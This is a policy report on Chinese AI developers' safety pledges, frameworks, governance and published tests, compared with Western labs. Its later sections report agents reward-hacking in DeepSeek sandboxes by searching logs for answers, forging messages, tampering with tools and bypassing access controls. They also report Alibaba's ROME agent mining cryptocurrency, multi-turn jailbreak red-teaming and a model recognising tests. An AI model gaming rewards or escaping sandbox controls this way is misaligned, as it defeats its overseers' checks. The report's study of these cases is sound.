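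### What the signatories have delivered

Companies that signed the Seoul commitments agreed to publish a safety framework, and outsiders can easily check whether they have. METR, an American non-profit that tests frontier models, kept a list called *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. A copy from November 2025 includes Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI among the companies that had not published a framework. Some entries were probably out of date by then, since the list still gave the beta version of OpenAI's framework, which the company had replaced. In October 2025 Elmgren and colleagues also concluded that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the commitments.

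The evidence about Zhipu is conflicting. In July 2025 the company told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, that it had run its final safety evaluations on the same version of its flagship model that it released. OpenAI and xAI gave the same answer. This matters because further training after the tests can make their results invalid. In November 2025 the institute listed Zhipu's safety framework as published, with implementation in progress.

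Zhipu may have published something between October and November, or the Institute may have counted a document that the other two would not accept as a framework for severe risks. In autumn 2025, Zhipu claimed to be doing some of the work the Seoul commitments call for, but it is doubtful that it had published the policy it promised. Neither MiniMax nor 01.AI has a comparable entry in its favour. All these checks are about a year old, and a framework published since would change the result.

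Signatories outside China have a mixed record too. On METR's list, 11 of the 17 had published a framework, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Mistral in France, Inflection and Nvidia in the United States and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates had not published one. The 11 also exclude IBM, which had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung, whose framework was for AI on its devices. None of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework, though three companies are too few to support much of a conclusion about a country.

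Developers also promised to implement their frameworks as well as publish them. The Future of Life Institute's November comparison included five Western developers. The institute judged that two had substantially implemented their frameworks and one was still doing so, but it could not tell for the other two.

The AIIA commitments are easier to meet, and the signatories' record on them looks better. Eighteen companies disclosed their practices in July 2025. At most five companies had joined after the original 17, so if only signatories took part, at least 13 of the originals disclosed. The reader who defended DeepSeek says it was one of them. Given the count, Baidu, MiniMax and ByteDance's cloud unit probably were too.

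More specific information is available about some companies. CAICT reported in January 2026 that Alibaba and Tencent had set up bodies to govern AI safety and that China Mobile had issued internal guidelines on AI risks. In September 2026, Mint's *As US giants OpenAI and Anthropic warn about risks* summarised what three developers said about themselves. DeepSeek said it red-teamed its models throughout development and used safety data in training. It also advised people who run agents to limit the agents' permissions and require human approval for significant operations. Alibaba's Qwen team listed principles such as reliability, privacy and human oversight. Tencent described a framework covering data, algorithms and operations.

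These statements are consistent with the AIIA promises, but almost any responsible company could make them, and outsiders have little to check them against. CAICT's report cites Alibaba's compliance rules on personal information, content safety, model security and intellectual property as an example of how a company sets basic limits, but it uses a US company, OpenAI, as its example of how a company decides which frontier risks it will accept.

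### Whether the pledges show convergence

Singer sees the AIIA commitments as evidence of a "surprising consensus" between Chinese and American developers on the need for safeguards. He notes that the Chinese text closely resembles the Seoul text, in places word for word, and thinks the drafters used it as their model. He argues that China often adopts an international idea by first launching a domestic version in the Party's own language. For example, China announced its Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before it signed the Bletchley Declaration, the statement from the first AI safety summit, held in Britain in 2023.

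Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese political language and media, thinks this reading wrongly assumes that shared words have the same meaning. In July 2025 he pointed out that 10 of the 17 original signatories had contributed to the national standard for generative AI, GB/T 45654-2025. He argues that when those companies promise to red-team a model for *anquan*, they probably mean the kind of test the standard prescribes, which puts the political security of the state first.

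Colville also asked chatbots from Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek, in English, to recommend Uyghur cultural preservation exchange programmes. The Zhipu and DeepSeek models named none and praised the government's protection of ethnic cultures. Alibaba's model recommended some programmes but also praised official work in the region.

Singer is right that the AIIA text borrows from the Seoul text. Seoul signatories agree to report a model's "capabilities, limitations, and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use", and AIIA signatories agree to describe its "capabilities, applicable fields, and limitations". Both groups promise to use AI on the great problems facing society. But much of the closest overlap comes from the Seoul text's opening list of good practices. The Chinese drafters also kept risk management over a model's whole life and the requirement to make particular people responsible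 for it. They left out the thresholds and the promise to stop, which Singer calls the fundamental focus of the Seoul commitments.

He suggests that red lines looked too restrictive at a time when Beijing wanted to show that it welcomed AI, after its earlier crackdown on technology companies. That is plausible, and it means the omission may have been deliberate. Singer also goes too far when he writes that both texts promise red-teaming to identify severe threats. The AIIA text's testing clause doesn't mention severe threats, and the fields it names, such as education and law, suggest concern about whether a model works reliably for customers.

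Colville's argument has the opposite weakness, because little of it comes from the pledge. Neither the 2024 nor the 2025 text mentions socialist values, political content or public opinion. The national standard falls under the CAC, while the pledge came from CAICT, a think tank under the industry ministry, and the two bodies have different jobs. His chatbot test shows that the companies censor their models, which the law requires anyway, but not what they intended when they signed the pledge. If the pledge were only about censorship, CAICT would have had little reason to refer companies to OpenAI and Anthropic for methods of evaluating risk.

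His warning that the same term can cover different tests is better supported. A company could meet the AIIA testing promise, as written, by asking its model the 2,000 questions that the standard calls for. Even CAICT describes the Seoul commitments as a promise to complete designated tests before release, but omits what a company must do when the results are bad.

The text is therefore evidence of convergence on procedure (having a safety team, testing before release and telling the public something about the results), but not on when a company should refuse to release a model. Brian Tse of Concordia AI told Reuters in September 2026, in a report carried by the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks and differ in "how risks are framed and prioritised". The pledges fit that description well. The Chinese texts mention misuse and uncontrollable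 systems, but as subjects for study and, since November 2026, as faults to catch while an agent is running.

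## Safety frameworks and who decides inside the companies

A developer that promises to hold back dangerous models has to settle beforehand what counts as dangerous, how it will identify such a model and who will decide whether to hold it back. It sets this out in a safety framework. Anthropic and OpenAI published the first two in late 2023, according to the *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association founded by large American developers.

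### How a framework works

Suppose a developer worries that its next model could help an untrained person make a dangerous virus. In its framework, the developer names that threat and sets a threshold, for example that a novice using the model must not be able to do laboratory work that normally takes a trained virologist. It chooses a test, such as giving novices a harmless task of similar difficulty and comparing those who use the model with those who don't. It states what it will do if the model makes a large difference. It might add safeguards and test again, keep the weights private or cancel the release. It also names a person or committee who can hold the model back, even after the company has announced a launch date.

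A framework missing one of these parts may have no effect. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which seven outside experts reviewed nine developers, gives the example of Elon Musk's xAI. The company has thresholds, but no procedure connects a breach to the decision to deploy, so the reviewers called the thresholds effectively non-binding.

Safety frameworks are often weakest on who has the power to stop a release, including at Western companies. OpenAI's leaders can override its internal review body, the Safety Advisory Group. The reviewers could not tell which body at Google DeepMind, if any, could halt a deployment independently of the executives.

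Under a strict framework, a developer that crosses a red line must pause until it has worked out how to make the system safe. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) describes this rule and adds that a developer could set a separate red line for publishing weights. A separate line suits Chinese developers well, because a model that is safe enough behind an API may still be too dangerous to publish.

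A company that wants a framework can start from METR's (2025) sample, which is written from the viewpoint of an imaginary developer, with blanks to fill in, and which anyone may copy. Running the tests and acting on the results is harder than writing the framework. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) finds that companies' existing approaches often lack the rigour of other high-risk industries, and models its own approach on aviation and nuclear power.

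### The Shanghai framework

The most detailed Chinese framework, the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, comes from outside the companies. Shanghai AI Laboratory, which Elmgren and colleagues describe as state-backed, published it with Concordia AI in July 2025. It does not bind DeepSeek, Alibaba or any other company. The two organisations offered it as an example for developers to adopt, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

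In the framework, a yellow line is an early warning that a model is approaching a dangerous level, and a red line marks an unacceptable risk. The yellow line comes from *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), an earlier paper from the laboratory that presents it as an extension of policies such as Anthropic's. Models below the yellow line need only basic testing, so a developer can save its most demanding tests for the models most likely to be dangerous.

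A second version followed in July 2026. Its red lines cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, large-scale persuasion and manipulation, and loss of control, according to a companion document for open-weight models, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). Concordia AI wrote the companion with Zhipu, which supplied three of the eight contributors.

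Shanghai AI Laboratory also tests other organisations' models against the lines. Its first test report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), covers seven risk areas, including uncontrolled AI research and development, in which AI systems help build other AI systems without adequate human control. Liu, Yu and colleagues published an updated version under the same title in February 2026.

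The lines divide models into three zones, and a model's zone determines what its developer should do. The last column of the table gives the advice Zhipu helped write for open-weight models.

| Zone | General rule | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Deploy with standard measures | Publish the weights with documentation, and watch for reports of harm |
| Yellow | Deploy only with stronger safeguards and authorisation | Release in stages, admit only vetted users, or offer an API while deciding about the weights |
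| Red | Restrict development and deployment | Suspend or postpone the release and evaluate the model again |

### Biological weapons, from threat to decision

One biological red line in the July 2025 framework is "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents". Testers use two sets of questions to assess how close a model comes to this line. WMDP-Bio uses multiple-choice questions as a proxy for knowledge useful in making biological weapons. LAB-Bench covers ordinary biology research tasks, such as interpreting figures and correcting laboratory protocols.

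If the results put the model in the green zone, the developer can release it. If the model approaches the yellow line, the developer should add protection and oversight before continuing. For a closed model, that can mean checking who the users are, blocking dangerous requests and answers, and supervising where the model runs. If the model crosses the red line, the developer should restrict its release or further work on it.

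The weak point of this procedure is deciding whether a benchmark score means that a model has crossed the red line. The red line concerns what people can do with the model, while the two benchmarks mostly measure what the model knows. Of two models that answer questions about pathogens equally well, one may be of little use to someone who cannot keep a cell culture alive, while the other might help that person correct their mistakes for weeks. Interpreting a score therefore requires judgment, and a company eager to launch has plenty of room to judge in its own favour.

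The procedure changes again if the developer wants to publish the weights. All three safeguards for a closed model in the yellow zone depend on the developer controlling access to the model. Tse and colleagues write that once the weights are public, safety training is the only protection that applies. An attacker can undo that training with a small number of harmful examples, and can get the model to write them.

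They therefore recommend testing the most dangerous version of the model that somebody else could make. For biological risks, testers would remove the model's refusals, train it further on dangerous biology and then measure what it can do. They would also compare the result with what an attacker could already get from existing tools, because only the added risk counts against the release. If the developer later changes the training data, the model's access to tools or the release plan, it should retest the affected parts.

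### Thresholds for open weights

Tse and colleagues argue that an open-weight model should count as crossing a threshold at a lower level of ability than a closed one because of who can use it. An ordinary user relies on known tricks for getting past refusals, while a skilled programmer can retrain a model on one machine. A professional team can do much more, and the best-resourced attackers have computing power and expertise comparable to a developer's. These groups also benefit from each other's work. Once one team has stripped the safeguards and uploaded its version, an ordinary user can download it without knowing how the team did it.

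They do not say how much lower the threshold should be, but recommend judging four things together: where the model will run, who might misuse it, what it can do, and how well society can withstand the harm. The release becomes unacceptable when the first three together outweigh the fourth.

The reasoning is sound, but it doesn't give a company a threshold that outsiders could tell it had crossed. Two honest reviewers could look at the same test results and put the model in different zones. The fourth factor makes the judgement harder still, because Tse and colleagues say that whether a model is acceptable may depend on the resilience of the society that receives it. Open weights reach every country at once, but Tse and colleagues don't say whether the developer should plan for a well-prepared country or a badly prepared one.

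Comparing a model with existing tools has a similar weakness. If Moonshot can point to a DeepSeek model that is already slightly more dangerous, and DeepSeek can later point to Moonshot's, each release adds little risk even as the total risk grows. Tse and colleagues recognise that small increases can add up and advise developers to review the trend periodically, but no single developer is responsible for the total.

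Tse and colleagues' treatment of loss of control is more debatable. They keep the Shanghai framework's red lines for it but leave it out of their list of risks that open weights make worse, because they see no substantial evidence that open weights increase this risk. Evidence may be lacking, but there is good reason to expect some effect. A developer that discovers its model has been deceiving its testers can switch the model off if it is closed, but if the weights are open, the developer can only ask people to stop using their copies.

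The companion document also contains no promise by Zhipu to classify its next GLM model by zone, publish the result or give anyone the power to suspend the release. Tse and colleagues do cite the staged release of GLM-5.3 as an example of good practice, so Zhipu can claim some experience with staged releases.

### Do the companies have frameworks of their own?

The Future of Life Institute found no published safety framework at Zhipu, Alibaba Cloud or DeepSeek in evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. This largely settles the conflicting evidence about Zhipu, whose framework the institute had listed as published in November 2025.

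The institute did not assess Moonshot, MiniMax or ByteDance. In November 2025, METR listed MiniMax among the companies without a framework. The evidence for Moonshot and ByteDance is indirect. The research firm SemiAnalysis examined releases by nine Chinese developers, including these three, up to 15 September 2026. It found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests covering cyber, biological and loss-of-control dangers, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. A company that had published a framework and was following it would normally have such results to show. It is therefore unlikely that any of the six had a working public framework in mid-September.

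Zhipu has since come closest to a safety framework, with the companion document of November 2026. In October, ByteDance announced a new safety team whose tasks include writing rules for model behaviour and building a system of safety evaluations. Both the rules and the evaluations could become parts of a framework, but they were still plans when the team was announced.

The institute's reviewers think the Chinese companies leave too much to the state, and wrote that deferring entirely to government guidance amounts to "complete passivity" as a strategy for highly advanced AI. The criticism is harsh, since a company that follows strict rules is doing something, but the gap is real. The binding rules do not require developers to assess the risks that come from a model's capabilities, as SemiAnalysis also concluded.

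### Who is responsible for safety

Zhipu was the only one of the three Chinese companies in the 2026 index to answer the institute's survey. Sixteen of the 34 questions concerned whistleblowing, and the rest covered outside testing before release, the company's own use of its models, and its safety practices and teams. The reviewers called Zhipu more transparent than its Chinese peers and credited it with some meaningful arrangements for responding to incidents and reducing threats from models it uses internally. But they found no clear governance structure, so an outsider who learned of a serious problem with a GLM model would not know who had to act on it.

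Alibaba divides safety work between the Qwen team, which handles safety in the model, and the group's security team. One advantage is that the security team doesn't depend on the model's success the way the Qwen team does. But the institute's summary does not show what happens if the two teams disagree about a launch, and its reviewers urged Alibaba to publish its governance structure. They gave the same advice to DeepSeek, where they reported no progress.

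Moonshot's known response is a review that was under way in September 2026. Mint reported that the company was conducting it because researchers had used its Kimi agents to obtain instructions for assassinations and biological weapons.

ByteDance has changed its organisation the most. In August 2026, TechNode reported that the company had set up a top-level department for AI data and safety. Its head is Wang Yinglei, a former TikTok executive who had overseen platform responsibility and livestreaming. The department operates alongside Seed, the team that builds ByteDance's models. It grew out of a global data team founded in 2023, and most of its reported work is finding, generating, cleaning and checking training data. That work affects safety, but it is very different from deciding whether a finished model is fit for release.

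The team that Seed announced in October is closer to a Western safety department. Its English name is Seed Model-Alignment & Preparedness, and "alignment" means making a model behave as people intend and within safety limits. According to Lianhe Zaobao's *字节跳动设立AI安全与对齐部门 防范AI代理风险*, the team focuses mainly on the safety of AI agents and the risk of models helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It takes over Seed's Responsible AI team and some staff from the team behind its chat models. According to the same article, Chinese developers have mostly handled this work within general corporate security and compliance, and Seed is the first Chinese frontier laboratory to create a separate department for it.

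The department plans to start by hiring ten researchers in Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose, California, a small group for a company of ByteDance's size. Seed said the team would have resources comparable to those of its frontier-model teams, according to The News International's *China's ByteDance makes major AI safety push with global hiring drive*. The promised share of computing power may matter more than headcount, because realistic tests of an agent can require many long runs. The team also plans safety audits at each stage of development and tests by outside institutions.

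ByteDance's Seed team describes safety and alignment as more than a defence against risk. A recruitment post quoted in IT Masters Mag's *ByteDance crea equipo de seguridad de AI* calls them core abilities that will determine whether companies can deploy models on a large scale. This gives ByteDance a commercial reason to fund the work, since few customers will let an agent control their computers if they can't trust it. That reason is weaker for biological weapons, because a model that could help a terrorist might still serve paying customers well.

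Yan Lin, who heads the new department, reports directly to Wu Yonghui, the head of Seed, so a warning can reach Wu without going through the managers of a particular model. But Wu is also responsible for building the models. Neither Lianhe Zaobao nor The News International mentions any right for Yan to block a release that Wu wants.

### Raising the alarm

Employees who think their company is about to release a dangerous model need someone to tell other than the manager who wants to release it. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers wrote that there was no clear whistleblowing channel, and asked Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek each to set up and publicise a whistleblower policy. Colville wrote in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, after moving to the Australian think tank ASPI, that many Chinese laboratories have no such policy and withhold details of their internal safety tests.

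A written policy wouldn't be enough by itself. The institute's reviewers considered Meta's policy reasonable in quality but thought the company undermined it by enforcing an agreement that forbids criticism of Meta. Still, without a policy, employees can't know which disclosures their company will tolerate.

Companies may not be free to publish what they find. Zhipu kept a public list of software flaws that GLM-5.3 had discovered, and said the list included only flaws that were already public. It later took the list down, and now says on its website that future findings will appear in state vulnerability databases. Colville sees this as a sign that disclosure depends on the government even when a laboratory is willing. Software flaws are a special case, because a public list can help attackers as well as defenders. But the example suggests that a Chinese company would consult the authorities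 before telling the public about a dangerous ability in its own model.

### Who can stop a release

No published document or reported arrangement at these companies gives a named person or committee the power to stop a release. The second version of Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework covers risk committees, review boards and lines of accountability inside a company, but the laboratory has no authority over other developers, so each would have to create these itself. The teams at Alibaba and ByteDance can presumably object to a launch, but it is not public whether anyone must heed their objections.

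*Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* (Ding and Anderson, November 2026) reports that Alibaba withheld the weights of its newest flagship model, and that Tencent and Moonshot reduced their models' hacking ability before release. It does not identify who in each company decided or by what standard. Senior executives most likely decided case by case. Some of these choices were cautious, but executives can choose differently next time without breaking any rule known to outsiders.

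The state has the clearest power to stop a release. The CAC can already keep a chatbot from opening to the Chinese public. Export controls that two ministries proposed on 16 October 2026 would go further and ban the export of AI with high success rates at running malicious code, escaping sandboxes and copying itself, according to Colville. These criteria resemble the red lines in a safety framework, but they would be legally binding.

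Other frontier models would need an export licence. Developers that publish their weights would get it through an "automatic" procedure, but nobody yet knows how fast that would be. Colville expects the ministries to use the procedure mainly to monitor releases, though he notes that they could also use it to delay or block one. The proposal is a draft. It covers exports, so a developer whose model crossed one of these lines could apparently still finish it and offer it in China if it passed the CAC's tests.

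## What developers test and publish with their models

Developers need test results to decide whether to release a model. They publish some of these results in model cards and in technical reports, which are long papers explaining how they built the model. Most of the published results measure how useful the model is. Results that bear on safety often appear elsewhere, such as among the coding scores or in a paper about servers.

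### DeepSeek: from refusals to hacking scores

DeepSeek's fullest safety publication is still the report attached to its R1 paper, which appeared in *Nature* in September 2025. The company tested R1 and several competing models on public benchmarks of harmful requests, social bias and excessive refusal, and also tested them in dozens of languages. It concluded that R1 by itself was moderately safe, about the same as a 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o.

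DeepSeek's own service has a second layer of protection. Software checks each conversation against a list of risky keywords and sends suspicious conversations to another DeepSeek model, which judges whether the answer is acceptable. R1 scored better with this layer, especially against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's refusals. DeepSeek advised people who download the weights to build something similar.

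These tests show how often R1 refuses, not what it could do without its refusals.

DeepSeek did not keep up even this level of disclosure. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* noted that the company did not appear to have done any safety testing before releasing V3.2 in December 2025. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave DeepSeek an F for risk assessment in their 2026 index, a grade that covers dangerous-capability evaluations, trials with human participants, outside testing and rewards for people who report flaws.

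The company tests other things in great detail. One table in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) compares V4-Pro with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on Chinese business and technical writing, including 527 reports.

The newest report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), has no safety section but reports results for three cybersecurity benchmarks. CyberGym tests whether an agent can reproduce known flaws in real software, ExploitGym tests whether it can exploit flaws, and SEC-Bench Pro is a further set of security tasks. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model solved, with a dash where DeepSeek lists no score.

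| Model | CyberGym | SEC-Bench Pro | ExploitGym |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 76.7 | 30.9 | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 83.3 | 56.4 | 5.4 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 88.1 | 62.8 | 15.3 |
| Zhipu GLM-5.3 | 84.5 | – | 15.0 |
| Moonshot Kimi K3 | 80.0 | – | – |
| OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.5 | 74.3 | 33.7 |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 5 | – | – | 22.1 |

V4.1-Flash scores higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on the hacking benchmark CyberGym, but solves fewer than half as many tasks on ExploitGym. ExploitGym is more informative because CyberGym no longer separates the strongest models well. The Flash model also improved more on ExploitGym, going from solving almost none of the tasks to about one in seven in a single update.

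DeepSeek presents these figures as "a new state of the art among open-source models". In the evaluation's only sentence on misuse, it notes that the skills are dual-use, meaning that they serve attackers as well as defenders, and encourages people to use them responsibly, for example to find and fix flaws. DeepSeek names no score that would have made it hold back the weights. Its limitations section covers only whether the new memory-saving design could make the model perform worse on unusual inputs.

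The scores are still useful because Chinese developers seldom publish capability results like these, and outsiders can compare them with other models' scores. But the report contains no equivalent results for biology or chemistry.

### Agents that cheat

DeepSeek has been more open about how its agents misbehave during training. It trains them by reinforcement learning, in which an agent attempts a task in a sandbox, a program scores the result, and training strengthens whatever behaviour led to a high score. An agent that finds a leaked answer can score as well as one that solves the problem, which researchers call reward hacking. Training then makes the agent more likely to look for leaks.

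Cheating is relevant to loss of control because an agent that cheats is pursuing its score in ways its developers did not intend and may not notice. As the agent gets better at hacking, it has more ways to do this.

*DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the platform on which DeepSeek runs these sandboxes. One unit of about 160 servers runs roughly three million sandboxes on a typical day, too many for people to watch. Agents searched logs and internal communication channels for leftover answers. Some tried to forge messages that looked like user requests, and some tampered with the program that carries out commands. Others scanned the network for services they could reach, or downloaded newer versions of software that already contained the solution.

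DeepSeek responded by restricting which files and channels an agent could use. One agent then tried to bypass the new restriction with a low-level file system function. The attempt corrupted the file system and forced it to shut down.

Other damage was accidental. One agent crashed its machine's operating system with an ordinary text search that strayed into system files. In a hacking exercise, another ran its attack commands inside its own container instead of sending them to the target machine, and crashed its system. Huang and colleagues treat these cases separately from the search for answers, which is sensible because blunders need different remedies from attempts to work around a barrier.

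DeepSeek tries to prevent cheating at several points:

- **Building the task.** One agent sets up the environment and removes traces of the solution. Several others then attempt the task, and an independent inspection agent looks for errors and ways to cheat. A repair agent fixes whatever it finds, and the task goes through the checks again.
- **Running the task.** Access rules limit the files and channels an agent can use, even when it has full administrator rights inside the sandbox. Network rules allow only the connections that the task needs.
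- **Scoring the attempt.** If an agent crashes its environment, the training system counts the attempt as a failure.

How well this works is unclear. Huang and colleagues measured the platform's speed and its memory and disk use, but did not evaluate the access controls, which they say address only part of the problem. DeepSeek's researchers also say they "frequently" saw agents attempt reward hacking or crash their environments, but they give examples without rates, so readers cannot tell whether reward hacking is more or less common in V4.1-Flash than in V4.

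Before testing its coding agents, DeepSeek restricted their internet access and deleted project histories and stored files that might contain answers. It still saw agents looking for shortcuts, such as taking apart core Ubuntu Linux packages during CyberGym. Some of the published 88.1% score could therefore come from shortcuts rather than the skill the benchmark is meant to measure.

Xiaomi, the phone and electronics maker, went further with its own model. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes how the company saw a tendency toward reward hacking in early experiments and added examples of proper behaviour to an intermediate stage of training. Xiaomi also built a "hack agent" solely to find ways to cheat in the training tasks, and it found many that the developers had missed. They closed these gaps and reran the agent until it could find no more. A more capable agent might still find some, but Xiaomi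 gives a clear end point for its testing, which DeepSeek does not.

The two approaches also differ in what they change. DeepSeek's reported measures act mostly on the agent's surroundings. They protect the training run, make the scores more accurate, and give the agent fewer chances to learn that cheating is rewarded. They do not show whether the finished model still looks for shortcuts when it can. This matters for an open-weight model because other people run it on their own computers, without the access rules on DeepSeek's servers. Users would learn more from a test in an unfamiliar environment with an obvious opportunity to cheat.

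### Alibaba and the Qwen3Guard filter

Alibaba's best-documented safety work is Qwen3Guard, a separate family of small models that check users' messages and a chatbot's answers. Alibaba published the models for anyone to use with any chatbot. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) identifies two weaknesses in earlier filters. Those filters could only label a text safe or unsafe, although organisations disagree about what counts as unsafe, and they could not check an answer until it was complete.

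Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", for texts that are acceptable in some contexts but not others. A children's service might block them, while a research tool might let them through. The filter counts controversial texts as unsafe in its strict setting and safe in its loose one.

The filter comes in two versions. The first, Generative Qwen3Guard, reads a whole text and writes a verdict. The second, Stream Qwen3Guard, checks an answer while the chatbot is still writing it. With the second version, a check runs like this:

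1. The user sends a prompt, and the filter labels it safe, controversial or unsafe. It also names the kind of harm, such as violence, self-harm, or politically sensitive topics.
2. The operator's software blocks the prompt or passes it to the chatbot, depending on the label and the chosen setting.
3. The chatbot begins to answer. It writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.
4. After each new token, the filter labels the answer again, taking into account everything written so far.
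5. If the label turns unsafe, the operator's software can stop the answer before the user sees the rest.

Suppose a user asks a harmless-looking chemistry question, and the answer drifts from general principles into instructions for making a poison. A filter that checks only the finished answer would catch the instructions after the user had already read them on the screen. A filter that checks each token can stop the answer near the first dangerous sentence, but it has to classify the answer from less text, and harmful and harmless answers often begin the same way.

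Alibaba claims the best results of any such filter on English, Chinese and multilingual benchmarks. *OpenGuardrails* (2025), a paper on a competing filter, lists scores on one benchmark of multilingual answers. The scores are for the generative version and use the F1 measure, which combines two rates: the proportion of harmful answers that the filter catches (recall) and the proportion of its alarms that are correct (precision). The formula is

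F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

A filter that makes no mistakes scores 100.

| Filter | Average F1, all languages | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, 4 billion parameters (strict) | 78.1 | 79.3 | 77.6 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion parameters (strict) | 77.6 | 78.4 | 76.6 |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion parameters (strict) | 74.2 | 75.7 | 74.0 |
| NemoGuard, 8 billion parameters | 69.5 | 76.9 | 69.0 |
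| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion parameters | 65.8 | 69.7 | 62.8 |
| WildGuard, 7 billion parameters | 63.5 | 74.5 | 70.8 |

Qwen3Guard's advantage is mainly outside English. NemoGuard comes within a few points of it in English but falls well behind in Chinese, and WildGuard drops to 44.4 in Arabic, compared with 78.6 for the middle-sized Qwen3Guard. Size matters little, and even the smallest version beats every competitor in the table on average. Switching between the strict and loose settings changes the score by less than two points in any language.

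With a score of 78 and equal precision and recall, the filter would miss 22 of every 100 harmful answers, and 22 of every 100 alarms would be false. False alarms would make up a larger share in ordinary use, because harmful answers are much rarer there than in a benchmark. If 100 of 100,000 answers were harmful, a filter that caught 78% of harmful answers and wrongly flagged 5% of harmless ones would catch 78 and raise 4,995 false alarms. An operator would then have to accept that many harmless answers are blocked or make the filter less sensitive.

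The filter's scores measure how well it recognises harmful text, not how often the Qwen models produce such text or what they could teach an attacker. Alibaba publishes less on those questions, and it gave no measurements with its safety claims for Qwen4-Max. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave the company an F for risk assessment too, although they found that its models did better than expected on safety benchmarks run by others.

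The same reviewers did credit Alibaba with disclosing more than its peers about misalignment, the tendency of a model to act against its developers' intentions. A team linked to the company described one case, involving an agent it built called ROME, in its own technical report. Digital Trends' *Chinese AI agents are learning the same bad habits*, which summarises a Reuters investigation, reports that ROME contacted an outside computer on its own and began mining cryptocurrency until security systems stopped it. Publishing such an embarrassing failure deserves credit because outsiders can learn from it, but one incident doesn't show how often Alibaba's agents do such things.

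### Zhipu

Zhipu's published safety results mostly concern content. In August 2025, it reported that GLM-4.5 scored about 90% on SafetyBench, a set of multiple-choice questions in Chinese and English on subjects such as illegal activities, mental health, privacy and bias. The model scored lowest on bias. Picking the safe answer from a list is easier than giving a safe answer to a manipulative user, and a model that can identify something as dangerous may still explain how to do it.

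Zhipu's testing for severe harm did not clearly improve with the GLM-5 series. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave the company an F for risk assessment, based on evidence collected up to June 2026, when its flagship model already belonged to that series. They gave it a C- for current harms, a category that includes independent benchmarks of harmful output, privacy and incident handling. They also noted some safety research built into its products.

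Other information about GLM-5.3 comes from its competitor DeepSeek, whose comparison puts it level with GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym and almost level with V4.1-Flash on ExploitGym. These results place it among the most capable open-weight hacking models of its time. Zhipu's withdrawn list of software flaws also suggested strong hacking ability, but a list of successes does not show how often a model fails or whether it can turn a flaw into an attack.

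### Moonshot

When Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, it published more safety results than most developers do. K2's technical report has a section on red-teaming with Promptfoo, an open-source tool that automatically generates attacks on a model. Moonshot compared K2 with models from DeepSeek and Alibaba on requests involving harmful content, crime (including chemical and biological weapons), misinformation, privacy and security.

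For each subject, Promptfoo first asked directly and then tried various disguises. Some attacks encoded the request or hid instructions in other text. In the hardest, an attacking program rewrote its prompt after each refusal or led the model towards the harmful subject over several turns. K2 refused nearly all the direct requests for harmful content but did much worse against some of the persistent attacks. Those attacks matter because somebody who seriously wants dangerous help will try more than once. As with R1, the test measured the model's willingness to help, not its ability.

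By the time of Kimi K3, the main new evidence came from outside the company. Moonshot released the model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a joint government test from that period. Testing between the API launch and the release of the weights gives a developer a chance to respond to the results, but only if it is willing to delay the release.

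Moonshot reported cyber scores for Kimi K3.1 Pro with and without the restriction on its training data. These are more useful than DeepSeek's scores because they show how much difference a safeguard made. There is no similar comparison for biological weapons or deception.

### MiniMax, ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu

The other four companies have published little that would let an outsider judge severe risks, which fits SemiAnalysis's finding about major Chinese developers in general. Chinese law requires content tests of all four, but the scores remain private. Tencent's work on limiting its newest model's hacking ability and ByteDance's new safety team may soon produce publishable results.

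### What a fuller disclosure contains

American developers usually publish a system card with each major model. The card covers the model's safety tests and the decision to release it. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek's *Nature* paper both appeared in September 2025, so they can be used to compare what a closed and an open developer disclosed.

Much of Anthropic's card, like DeepSeek's report, covers harmful requests, bias, excessive refusal and resistance to manipulation. Anthropic also tested whether the model could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carry out cyberattacks or do AI research by itself. It compared the results with the thresholds in its safety framework to choose the level of protection for the release. The card gives the evidence and reasoning behind that choice, so readers can decide whether they agree with it.

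The Sonnet 4.5 system card also has a chapter on reward hacking and a long assessment of deception, sabotage and similar behaviour. Outside testers, including UK AISI, examined the model before its release. Anthropic reported that the model sometimes recognised that it was being tested, which makes its good behaviour in tests less reassuring.

Such a card is only limited evidence of safety. The developer chooses most of the tests, and the Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave even Anthropic only a C+ for risk assessment. But a Chinese developer could copy the basic structure without revealing trade secrets, since the card is mostly test results and an explanation of what the company did about them.

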